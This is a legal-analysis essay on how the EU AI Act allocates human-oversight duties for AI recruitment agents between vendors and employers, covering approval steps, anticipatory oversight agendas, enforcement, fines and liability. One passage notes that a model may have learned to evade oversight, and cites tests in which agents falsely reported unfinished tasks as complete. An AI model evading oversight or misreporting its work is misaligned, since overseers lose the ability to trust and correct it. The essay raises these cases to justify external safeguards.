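| Ranks 60 candidates | Yes, by opening the files | Yes, until someone acts on the ranking |
| Books an interview | Yes, in the calendar | Mostly, though the candidate may have taken a day off |
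| Pays for a job advertisement | Only if the payment waits for approval | Depends on the refund terms |
| Emails a rejection | Only if the email waits for approval | No, the recruiter can only send a correction |
| Sends a candidate's file to an outside testing service | Only if the transfer waits for approval | No, once the service has copied it |

The employer can technically stop this agent easily by cutting off its access to the mailbox and calendar, but knowing when to do so is hard. At one message every two seconds, the agent writes to 150 people in five minutes. A stop may also leave some candidates invited and others waiting for an answer. To reach the safe state that point (e) requires, the recruiter would need a list of what the agent has told each person.

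Gardhouse and colleagues are right about the practical difficulty, but they read Article 14(4) more strictly than its wording requires. Overseers must be able to "duly monitor" the system, which need not mean following every step as it happens. The article requires the five abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. Wojdyło reads point (d) as allowing even an irreversible action if a person can intervene before it.

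### When checking afterwards is not enough

*AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes retrospective oversight, in which people review actions afterwards, from real-time oversight, in which they can intervene while the agent is working, and continuous oversight, in which they monitor the whole system on an ongoing basis. For irreversible actions, such as emails to third parties and financial transactions, the paper considers retrospective review insufficient if the provider's risk management finds that the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, ways to undo actions where possible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

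An email telling a candidate where to park is as irreversible as a rejection email, but nobody needs to approve it. Paying for an advertisement usually puts only the employer's money at risk, so Article 14 would not require approval, although the finance department might. That reasoning would not cover paying to show the advertisement only to young men, which could discriminate against other potential applicants.

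Approval also takes time. Suppose the agent examines 2,000 profiles for the supervisor's job, 60 people apply, and the agent proposes rejecting 52 of them. Checking every profile for half a minute would take the recruiter nearly 17 hours, while checking only the 52 proposed rejections for three minutes each would take about two and a half. If the recruiter had to approve every step, the agent would save little time, and the recruiter would probably start approving the prompts without reading them.

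*AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests pausing only the steps that depend on an action awaiting approval. While the recruiter considers one rejection, the agent could keep booking interviews with other candidates but could not give away that candidate's slot. It also recommends varying the level of oversight from case to case, so that a candidate just below the cut-off would get more attention than one far below it. According to the paper, no existing infrastructure for controlling agents does this.

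The limits must also hold when the agent does not follow its instructions. An instruction not to send rejections is no safeguard, because the underlying model may not follow it. The model may even have learned to evade oversight during training, from examples in its training text or because evasion earned rewards. It is safer to give the agent a mailbox connection that cannot send a rejection until a recruiter approves it. The vendor has to build that restriction, even if the employer decides which actions it covers.

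The recruiter can't rely on the agent's own account either. The paper cites tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. The record of who received a message should therefore come from the mail server.

### Writing the limits down first

An overseer who approves or reviews actions one at a time can still miss a pattern across them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because their requests come at short notice. The recruitment agent could create a similar pattern by giving interview slots to whoever answers first. People who work shifts or care for children would reply later and find the slots gone, though each booking would look reasonable.

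The paper proposes anticipatory oversight, in which a person decides before the agent starts under what conditions it may act. The paper calls these conditions a normative agenda. Afterwards, the person compares the agent's actions with the agenda and revises it. If the recruiter sees that shift workers keep missing out, for example, the next agenda could hold half the slots open for three days. The agenda also specifies when the agent must hand over to a person, so anticipatory oversight supplements approval and intervention.

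An agenda has four parts. For the recruitment agent, the vendor could prepare something for each, but some decisions only the employer can make.

| Part of the agenda | What the vendor can prepare | What only the employer can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Fields for the goal, deadline and priorities | Whether speed or a broad range of candidates matters more for this job |
| Authorisation boundaries | A set of tested tools, with a lock for each | Which mailbox and records to connect, how much the agent may spend, and whom it must not contact |
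| Considerations, for cases that no rule settles | Warnings about typical patterns, such as favouring quick replies | Which commitments apply, such as a promise to consider existing staff first |
| Escalation triggers | Alerts, and a minimum set of approvals that customers can't switch off | Which other actions need approval, who gives it, and who stands in when that person is away |

The employer must also decide who reads the record of each vacancy and who may change the agenda. In a firm with one recruiter, the same person may have to do both.

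### How the agenda fits Article 14(4)

The paper sets three requirements for the technology. Inspectability means people can compare the agent's record with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. The paper links this to point (a), on understanding and monitoring, which it fits closely. A recruiter who can see reply times and bookings for a whole vacancy can detect the problem with shift workers.

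Articulability means that the agenda can express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. The paper links it to point (c), on interpreting the output, but that link is weaker. Knowing that the agent should give late repliers a fair chance helps the recruiter judge its bookings, but not understand why it gave a candidate a score of 82.

Modifiability means that changes to the agenda reach the agent reliably and soon enough. The paper connects modifiability and external limits, such as locks and alerts, to points (d) and (e), on overriding and stopping. Overriding and stopping depend mostly on the limits, since a revised agenda changes only what the agent does next.

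The mapping leaves out point (b), on automation bias. This is a serious gap because a recruiter who reads an agent's well-written reasons after it has acted may accept them too readily. The vendor would still need something like planted errors to test whether people notice when the agent departs from the agenda.

### Does this move the split?

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* largely works within the Act's existing division of duties between provider and deployer. The provider's obligations under Articles 8 to 15 determine whether the agent's design allows this kind of oversight. The deployer's obligations under Article 26 govern how it uses the agent, and could include writing the agenda. Articles 20, 26(5) and 72 let the provider learn from use. For instance, if most employers add an approval step before the agent contacts their own staff, the provider could make that step the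 default. The paper also allows for providers to supply default agendas and escalation mechanisms.

In practice, though, the agenda does give the employer more say. Deciding which actions need approval means choosing an oversight measure, and Article 14(3) gives that choice to the provider before sale. With an agenda, the provider chooses the mechanism but the employer fills in much of the content, as with the sampling rule with blanks but on a larger scale.

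Under the current wording of Article 14(3)(b), the vendor could specify that the employer must complete an agenda before first use. The vendor could not leave everything blank, because it must show that the measures are commensurate with the risk. An agent that employers could set to reject everyone without review would be hard to defend. The vendor would therefore have to set minimum safeguards that employers can tighten but not relax.

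The employer's duty to write an agenda is less certain. The employer has to write one if the instructions require it, unless Gardhouse and colleagues are right that specified measures don't bind deployers. If the instructions don't mention an agenda, nothing in the Act clearly requires one.

The paper leaves open whether writing an agenda could turn the employer into a provider under Article 25. Writing one usually should not if the vendor planned for the settings, since a substantial modification is by definition an unplanned change. Similarly, *AI Agents Under EU Law* does not treat an agent's choice among documented and tested tools as a substantial modification. An employer that connects a tool the vendor never tested runs a greater risk of becoming a provider.

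The account of anticipatory oversight covers one person supervising one or more agents. Baum, Laux and their two co-authors say it needs further work before it applies to institutions or to several people who share oversight, but most deployers under the Act are institutions. At the employer, the recruiter, the head of recruitment and the finance department may all want different things from the agent, and the paper does not specify whose priorities should go into the agenda. The paper is also a philosophical argument, with no trial showing that agendas reduce harm, and it acknowledges that writing and reviewing them could become a formality.

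The paper expresses doubt that current technology meets its three requirements. It concludes that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if anticipatory oversight is necessary and the technology can't support it. It leaves open whether using the agent anyway would breach Article 14.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* reaches the firmer conclusion that a provider may not sell an agent for a high-risk use if the agent's behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. Such a provider can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did at the conformity assessment, so it can't show that the agent meets the requirements. The paper, which predates the Omnibus, presents this as the law already in force, but the rules for recruitment do not apply yet. The argument is sound for an agent that builds up memory from one vacancy to the next and finds new ways to combine its tools. The provider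 can avoid much of the problem by clearing the memory after each vacancy, fixing the set of tools and saving dated copies of the settings.

### Several agents, one system

The work may also be split among several agents, with one searching for people, another extracting their qualifications, a third ranking them and a fourth writing to them. The Commission's draft guidelines treat such a combination as a single AI system when deciding whether it is high-risk, if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, this prevents companies from escaping the rules by splitting a system up.

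The extraction agent might qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption on its own, because it performs only a narrow task. According to Enzai, a software vendor that quotes the draft, the agent loses the exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of the decisions. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives a similar example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system.

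Oversight should cover the same chain of agents. A recruiter who sees only the final message cannot tell that an applicant was rejected because the extraction agent missed a forklift licence. But the single-system rule concerns classification and does not settle who must design that oversight if the employer connected agents from four companies.

### Who provides an assembled agent?

An employer can assemble a recruitment agent without writing any code. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of a document summariser that takes on a new use case when someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, can make an organisation a provider.

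Article 25(1)(c) supports that warning, but it applies only if the original system was not already high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system may well be. If its maker presents it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude them if the advertising promotes them. If the final guidelines keep this reading, whether Article 25(1)(c) applies will depend on which system the employer starts with.

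| How the employer gets its agent | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| Buys a recruitment agent and fills in the settings that the vendor planned | The vendor |
| Uses a general-purpose agent whose maker clearly and consistently excludes recruitment | The employer, because it has changed the purpose |
| Uses a general-purpose agent that its maker presents as suitable for any office task | The maker, unless the employer changes the agent substantially |
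| Builds its own agent on another company's model and runs it under its own name | The employer, because it has developed the system |

Two employers could therefore give the same instruction to two similar products and have very different obligations, because one maker excluded recruitment and the other did not. If the exclusion makes the employer the provider, the employer would have to design the oversight itself, probably without the maker's help. If the maker of an agent for any office task is the provider, it must design oversight for recruiters whose work it may never have studied. That is the worst case for the division of duties, because the provider lacks even a specialist vendor's general knowledge of hiring.

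*AI Agents Under EU Law* advises makers of general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses both by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. A technical block protects employers better than a contract clause, because a manager who asks the agent to rank applicants finds out immediately that it won't. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle some of these cases. Until those are published, an employer that wants an agent for hiring is safer buying one from a vendor that accepts the provider's role in writing.

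## Who answers when oversight fails

A vendor that accepts the provider's role in writing does not take on the blame for everything that goes wrong afterwards. Suppose that from January to August 2028 the CV-screening tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The employer fills 40 vacancies in that time, and the recruiter invites the tool's top ten candidates for each one without objection. The tool went on sale after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk rules apply to it.

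One of the rejected women suspects that something is wrong. If the rejection affected her significantly, Article 86 entitles her to have the employer explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Neither article lets her see how women fared in the other 39 vacancies, so the authority has to find that out.

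### What the authority would have to show

Article 16(a) requires the vendor to ensure that its tool meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The recruiter's failure does not prove that the vendor breached this duty, because a careless recruiter can misuse a well-designed tool. The authority would have to show that the tool and its instructions did not enable a person to oversee it effectively. The authority might find that the screen shows the score before the CV, that the tool gives no overview of results by vacancy, or that the manual doesn't explain what to monitor.

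Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers have to check that their oversight measures work. If they are right, a vendor that never tested its warnings on recruiters has a weak case for saying that it isn't responsible for how recruiters think.

The vendor also has to provide evidence that could be used against it. Article 16(k) requires it to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, and Article 74 gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. With that data, the authority might show that the tool was biased because the vendor neglected its duties on data or risk management. That would often be easier than proving a breach of Article 14, so the authority may penalise the vendor for breaching those duties instead of for the failure of oversight.

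The employer's oversight duties are all in Article 26. The easiest charge to prove concerns the sampling rule in the vendor's manual, which called for 20 blind readings per vacancy, or 800 in all. If the logs contain none, the employer did not follow the instructions for use. A charge that the recruiter lacked the "necessary support" is harder to prove, because the authority has to collect rosters, targets and training records and then argue about how much time was enough.

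The employer may also have done everything the manual asked. The samples might have contained few strong applicants, and the manual might not have told anyone to compare men with women. There may then be no breach to punish, but under Article 82 the authority must still require the relevant operator to remove any risk that a compliant system presents to fundamental rights. This protects later applicants but does not settle who was at fault.

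The recruiter is not an operator, so the penalties in Article 99 do not apply to them. Their conduct matters only as evidence about the employer, such as whether the employer was negligent. The recruiter may also be the best witness. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, so the employer may not retaliate against a recruiter who reports that nobody does the sampling. It does not cover a recruiter who merely overrides too many scores.

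### Which duties carry the large fines

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provisions it lists. The Omnibus extended that list. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the list treats the duties that bear on oversight as follows.

| Duty | On the list in Article 99(4)? |
|---|---|
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Yes, through the provider's duties in Article 16 |
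| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | Yes, all of them |
| Help for a new provider, and written agreements with suppliers (Article 25(2) and (4)) | Yes, since the Omnibus |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | No |
| Explanation to the person affected (Article 86) | No |

An employer that ignores Article 4 or Article 27 may still face a penalty, because Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for any infringement by operators. The size of the penalty depends on national law.

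The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, can impose the Article 99(4) fines on the systems it supervises for breaches of any applicable provision, not only those listed there (Article 75c). These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A company that hired staff with a recruitment agent built on its own model could therefore face an Article 99(4) fine for neglecting AI literacy, while an employer that bought the CV-screening tool could not.

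For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A small vendor with a turnover of EUR 8 million risks a fine of at most EUR 240,000. If the employer is a retail group with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, it risks up to EUR 60 million for its part in the same failure. The authority must also weigh, among other things, how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and how far each company was responsible. Member states decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, so a municipality may face a smaller fine than a private employer, or none.

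The penalties chapter has applied since August 2025, but no one can be penalised for breaching Article 16 or Article 26 until the high-risk rules start to apply.

### Proving that the recruiter deferred

Laux and Ruschemeier think that a single decision will rarely show automation bias. Invented numbers make the difficulty clear. Suppose that a recruiter who judges independently agrees with the tool in 80% of cases, and one who defers to it agrees in 95%. An authority that considers both explanations equally likely learns almost nothing from one agreement, which raises the probability of deference from 50% to 54%:

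0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Many decisions together are much stronger evidence. If the recruiter agreed with the tool in 95 of 100 separate cases, that record would be about 12,000 times more likely from a recruiter who defers than from one who judges independently. But the authority needs the 80% figure for how often an independent recruiter agrees with the tool, and it can only get that from people who judged similar applications without seeing the scores. An employer that followed the sampling rule has such judgements on file. If the employer skipped the sampling, the authority can prove a breach of the instructions without them.

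Deferring is also not wrong in itself, since a recruiter should often agree with a good tool. To prove that the recruiter deferred wrongly, the authority has to know which hiring decisions were wrong, and people dispute that. As the 80% threshold example showed, an employer may consider a result fair even if it fails the vendor's own test. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the problem is worst in the courts, where the only way to check a judgment is another legal procedure.

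They consider expert testimony the only viable method for now. Experts could review what the recruiter knew about automation bias and check the time stamps for lapses of attention. Suppose the logs show that the recruiter opened 30 of 400 files, for nine seconds each. The recruiter may still have read printed copies, or needed only nine seconds to see that an applicant lacked a compulsory licence. Some logs may also be missing. If the authority asks for them in September, an employer that keeps logs for only the minimum six months will have deleted those from January and February.

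Re-enacting the oversight in an experiment would be more direct, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that it would usually cost too much and take too long. There is no standard test for automation bias yet, and a new one might not persuade a judge, because psychologists still debate how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour. If a case reached the Court of Justice, the parties' experts would matter a great deal, because that court relies heavily on what the parties submit.

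### Checklists and trials

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two ways of checking oversight, at opposite ends of a range.

| | Checklist | Trial with overseers |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor does | Ticks off items, such as a working stop button or training on over-reliance | Has people oversee the system for a set time and records whether they detect errors, step in and override correctly |
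| Cost | Low | High, because specialists have to plan, run and interpret it, and one study is often not enough |
| Main weakness | Can approve oversight that does not work | Results may not carry over to another workplace |
| When to repeat it | Unclear, including whether signs of failure should trigger a new check | Unclear, for example after an update or a change of staff |

The employer in the example could pass the checklist because it trained the recruiter, told them about automation bias and bought a tool with a stop button. The recruiter still let biased rankings through for eight months. A trial with planted errors would have been more likely to expose the problem, but only if the errors resembled the real one. A trial that presents one ranking at a time would not reveal a bias that can't be seen in any single ranking.

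The paper suggests combining the methods, with a trial when the checklist is inconclusive. That is sensible, but an authority should also ask for a trial when the checklist shows no problems and the results are bad. Test results from before the complaint are much better evidence than anything either company produces afterwards. The paper warns that, in hindsight, a company can justify any form of oversight as the best possible one, and a recruiter who knows about the investigation will read more carefully than before.

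Authorities have limited means of running such trials. Under Article 77, a body that enforces discrimination law may ask the market surveillance authority to organise testing if the documents are not enough. But this testing is of the AI system "through technical means", which more clearly covers feeding it matched CVs than watching recruiters at work.

### When each company blames the other

The vendor will say that the employer gave one recruiter too many applications and ignored the sampling rule, while the employer will blame a screen design that encouraged people to accept the ranking. Both may be right, and Laux and Ruschemeier find it unclear how to distinguish precisely between a breach of Article 14(4)(b) and a breach of Article 26(2).

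A provider or deployer can't defend itself just by blaming the other, because each has its own duties. The authority doesn't have to divide one fault between them.

| Vendor's tool and manual | Employer's staffing and procedures | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Inadequate | The employer risks a fine |
| Inadequate | Adequate | The vendor risks a fine |
| Inadequate | Inadequate | Both risk a fine, and each one's degree of responsibility affects the amount |
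| Adequate | Adequate | No fine, but the authority can require changes under Article 82 |

The split causes trouble in the last row because words such as "appropriate" and "necessary" are so open-ended that two mediocre efforts may both count as adequate, even though together they gave the applicants almost no protection. The same problem arises if the authority suspects both companies but can't prove a breach by either. The authority should therefore investigate them together, since the vendor holds the trial results and the employer holds the rosters, and each company's records help to check the other's account.

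### Compensation

A fine does not compensate the rejected women, and the Act gives them no claim for damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), it would have adjusted civil procedure to the problems of proving harm caused by AI. It covered claims based on fault, so it could have helped people sue deployers as well as providers. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and formally withdrew it later that year (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), and has not replaced it.

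The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists who they can sue, including importers, companies that put their own brand on a product and anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* gives a fallback order for reaching someone in the EU, starting with the manufacturer, then the importer, authorised representative, fulfilment service and distributor. Neither list includes companies that only use the product.

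The Directive will rarely help the rejected women. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data, but not missing out on a job. They would have to rely on discrimination law or data protection law instead. Under discrimination law, the employer must disprove discrimination once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it. Under data protection law, Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a vendor that only supplies the tool does not normally share the employer's responsibility for the data. In both cases the women would most naturally claim against the employer, although the vendor built the bias into the tool.

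Suppose hospital software recommends ten times the correct dose of insulin, a nurse approves it and the patient is injured. The patient can sue the manufacturer under the EU's product liability directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024). Suing the hospital requires another legal basis, and the Directive leaves open claims under a contract or for fault under national law. Under Article 13 of the Directive, the nurse's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient if the software was also defective.

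The patient also gets help with proof. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer refuses, the product is presumed defective, as *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains. The same presumption applies if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Article 14 of the AI Act probably counts as such a rule for medical devices once it applies, so proof that the software did not allow effective oversight could also establish the defect.

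Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that courts may also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use, and a causal link if the damage is typical of the defect. They may presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. Liability can also extend to defects that arise after the sale while the product is under the manufacturer's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a manufacturer keeps that control for as long as it can supply updates.

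These rules depend on national law, which member states have to adapt by 9 December 2026, and they cover products that go on the market from that day. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany became at least the fourth to finish when it published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Others may have finished since, but Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not even published a draft. Where a state is late, an injured person generally cannot invoke the Directive directly against a private company.

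The German law, unusually, also lets courts order third parties to disclose evidence, subject to rights of refusal and the protection of trade secrets. This helps when oversight is divided, because a patient suing the software's manufacturer could ask for the hospital's records of how the nurse worked, even though the hospital is not a defendant. If the hospital refused, however, the court would not presume a defect.

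### What contracts can settle

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real, if anything does. A customer can see that a supplier appointed an overseer and held a training course, but not whether that person would catch an error. Bauer's answer is a promise to pay if oversight fails. In a simplified form of the model, the promised sum L has to satisfy three conditions at once:

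v / θ ≤ L, L ≤ K and L ≤ m × v

Here v is the value of the work, θ the probability that the customer can prove a failure, K the money that the supplier can pay, and m the multiple of the loss that a court will enforce. If the work is worth EUR 40,000 and customers can prove half of all failures, the supplier has to promise at least EUR 80,000. If the supplier checks its AI with a second system built on the same model, the two will share some errors, so fewer failures will come to light and the supplier will have to promise more.

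A court that enforces only the actual loss would cut the EUR 80,000 to EUR 40,000, and the promise would then be too small to prove anything. Bauer counts courts in the United States and Austria among those that do this, whereas German judges may not reduce penalties agreed between merchants. Insurers also began to exclude generative AI from their cover in January 2026, which reduces K. The model is theoretical, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised an interest in maintaining the ability to oversee AI. But it explains why a vendor's general assurance about "meaningful human control" is worth little.

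The parties can avoid much of this by contracting for things they can observe. The CV vendor could promise a working override, access to logs and notice of every model update, and the employer could promise the blind readings and a quarterly test with planted errors. Part of the vendor's fee could depend on keeping its promises. For product liability, Reed Smith advises companies to settle who is responsible for safety updates, who indemnifies whom and who gets the information needed to defend a claim. An employer should ask for the same terms, because after a complaint it will need the vendor's records to explain what its recruiter saw.

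A contract between the vendor and the employer binds only those two companies. It can require the vendor to reimburse the employer for compensation paid to an applicant, but it can't transfer the employer's duties under Article 26 or stop an authority from fining either company. Whether one company may recover a fine from the other depends on national law.

Small customers will mostly sign the contract the vendor gives them, and many vendors will write that the customer is responsible for every hiring decision. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers. It does not mention contracts between providers and deployers, so a village school that wants better terms has to draft them itself.
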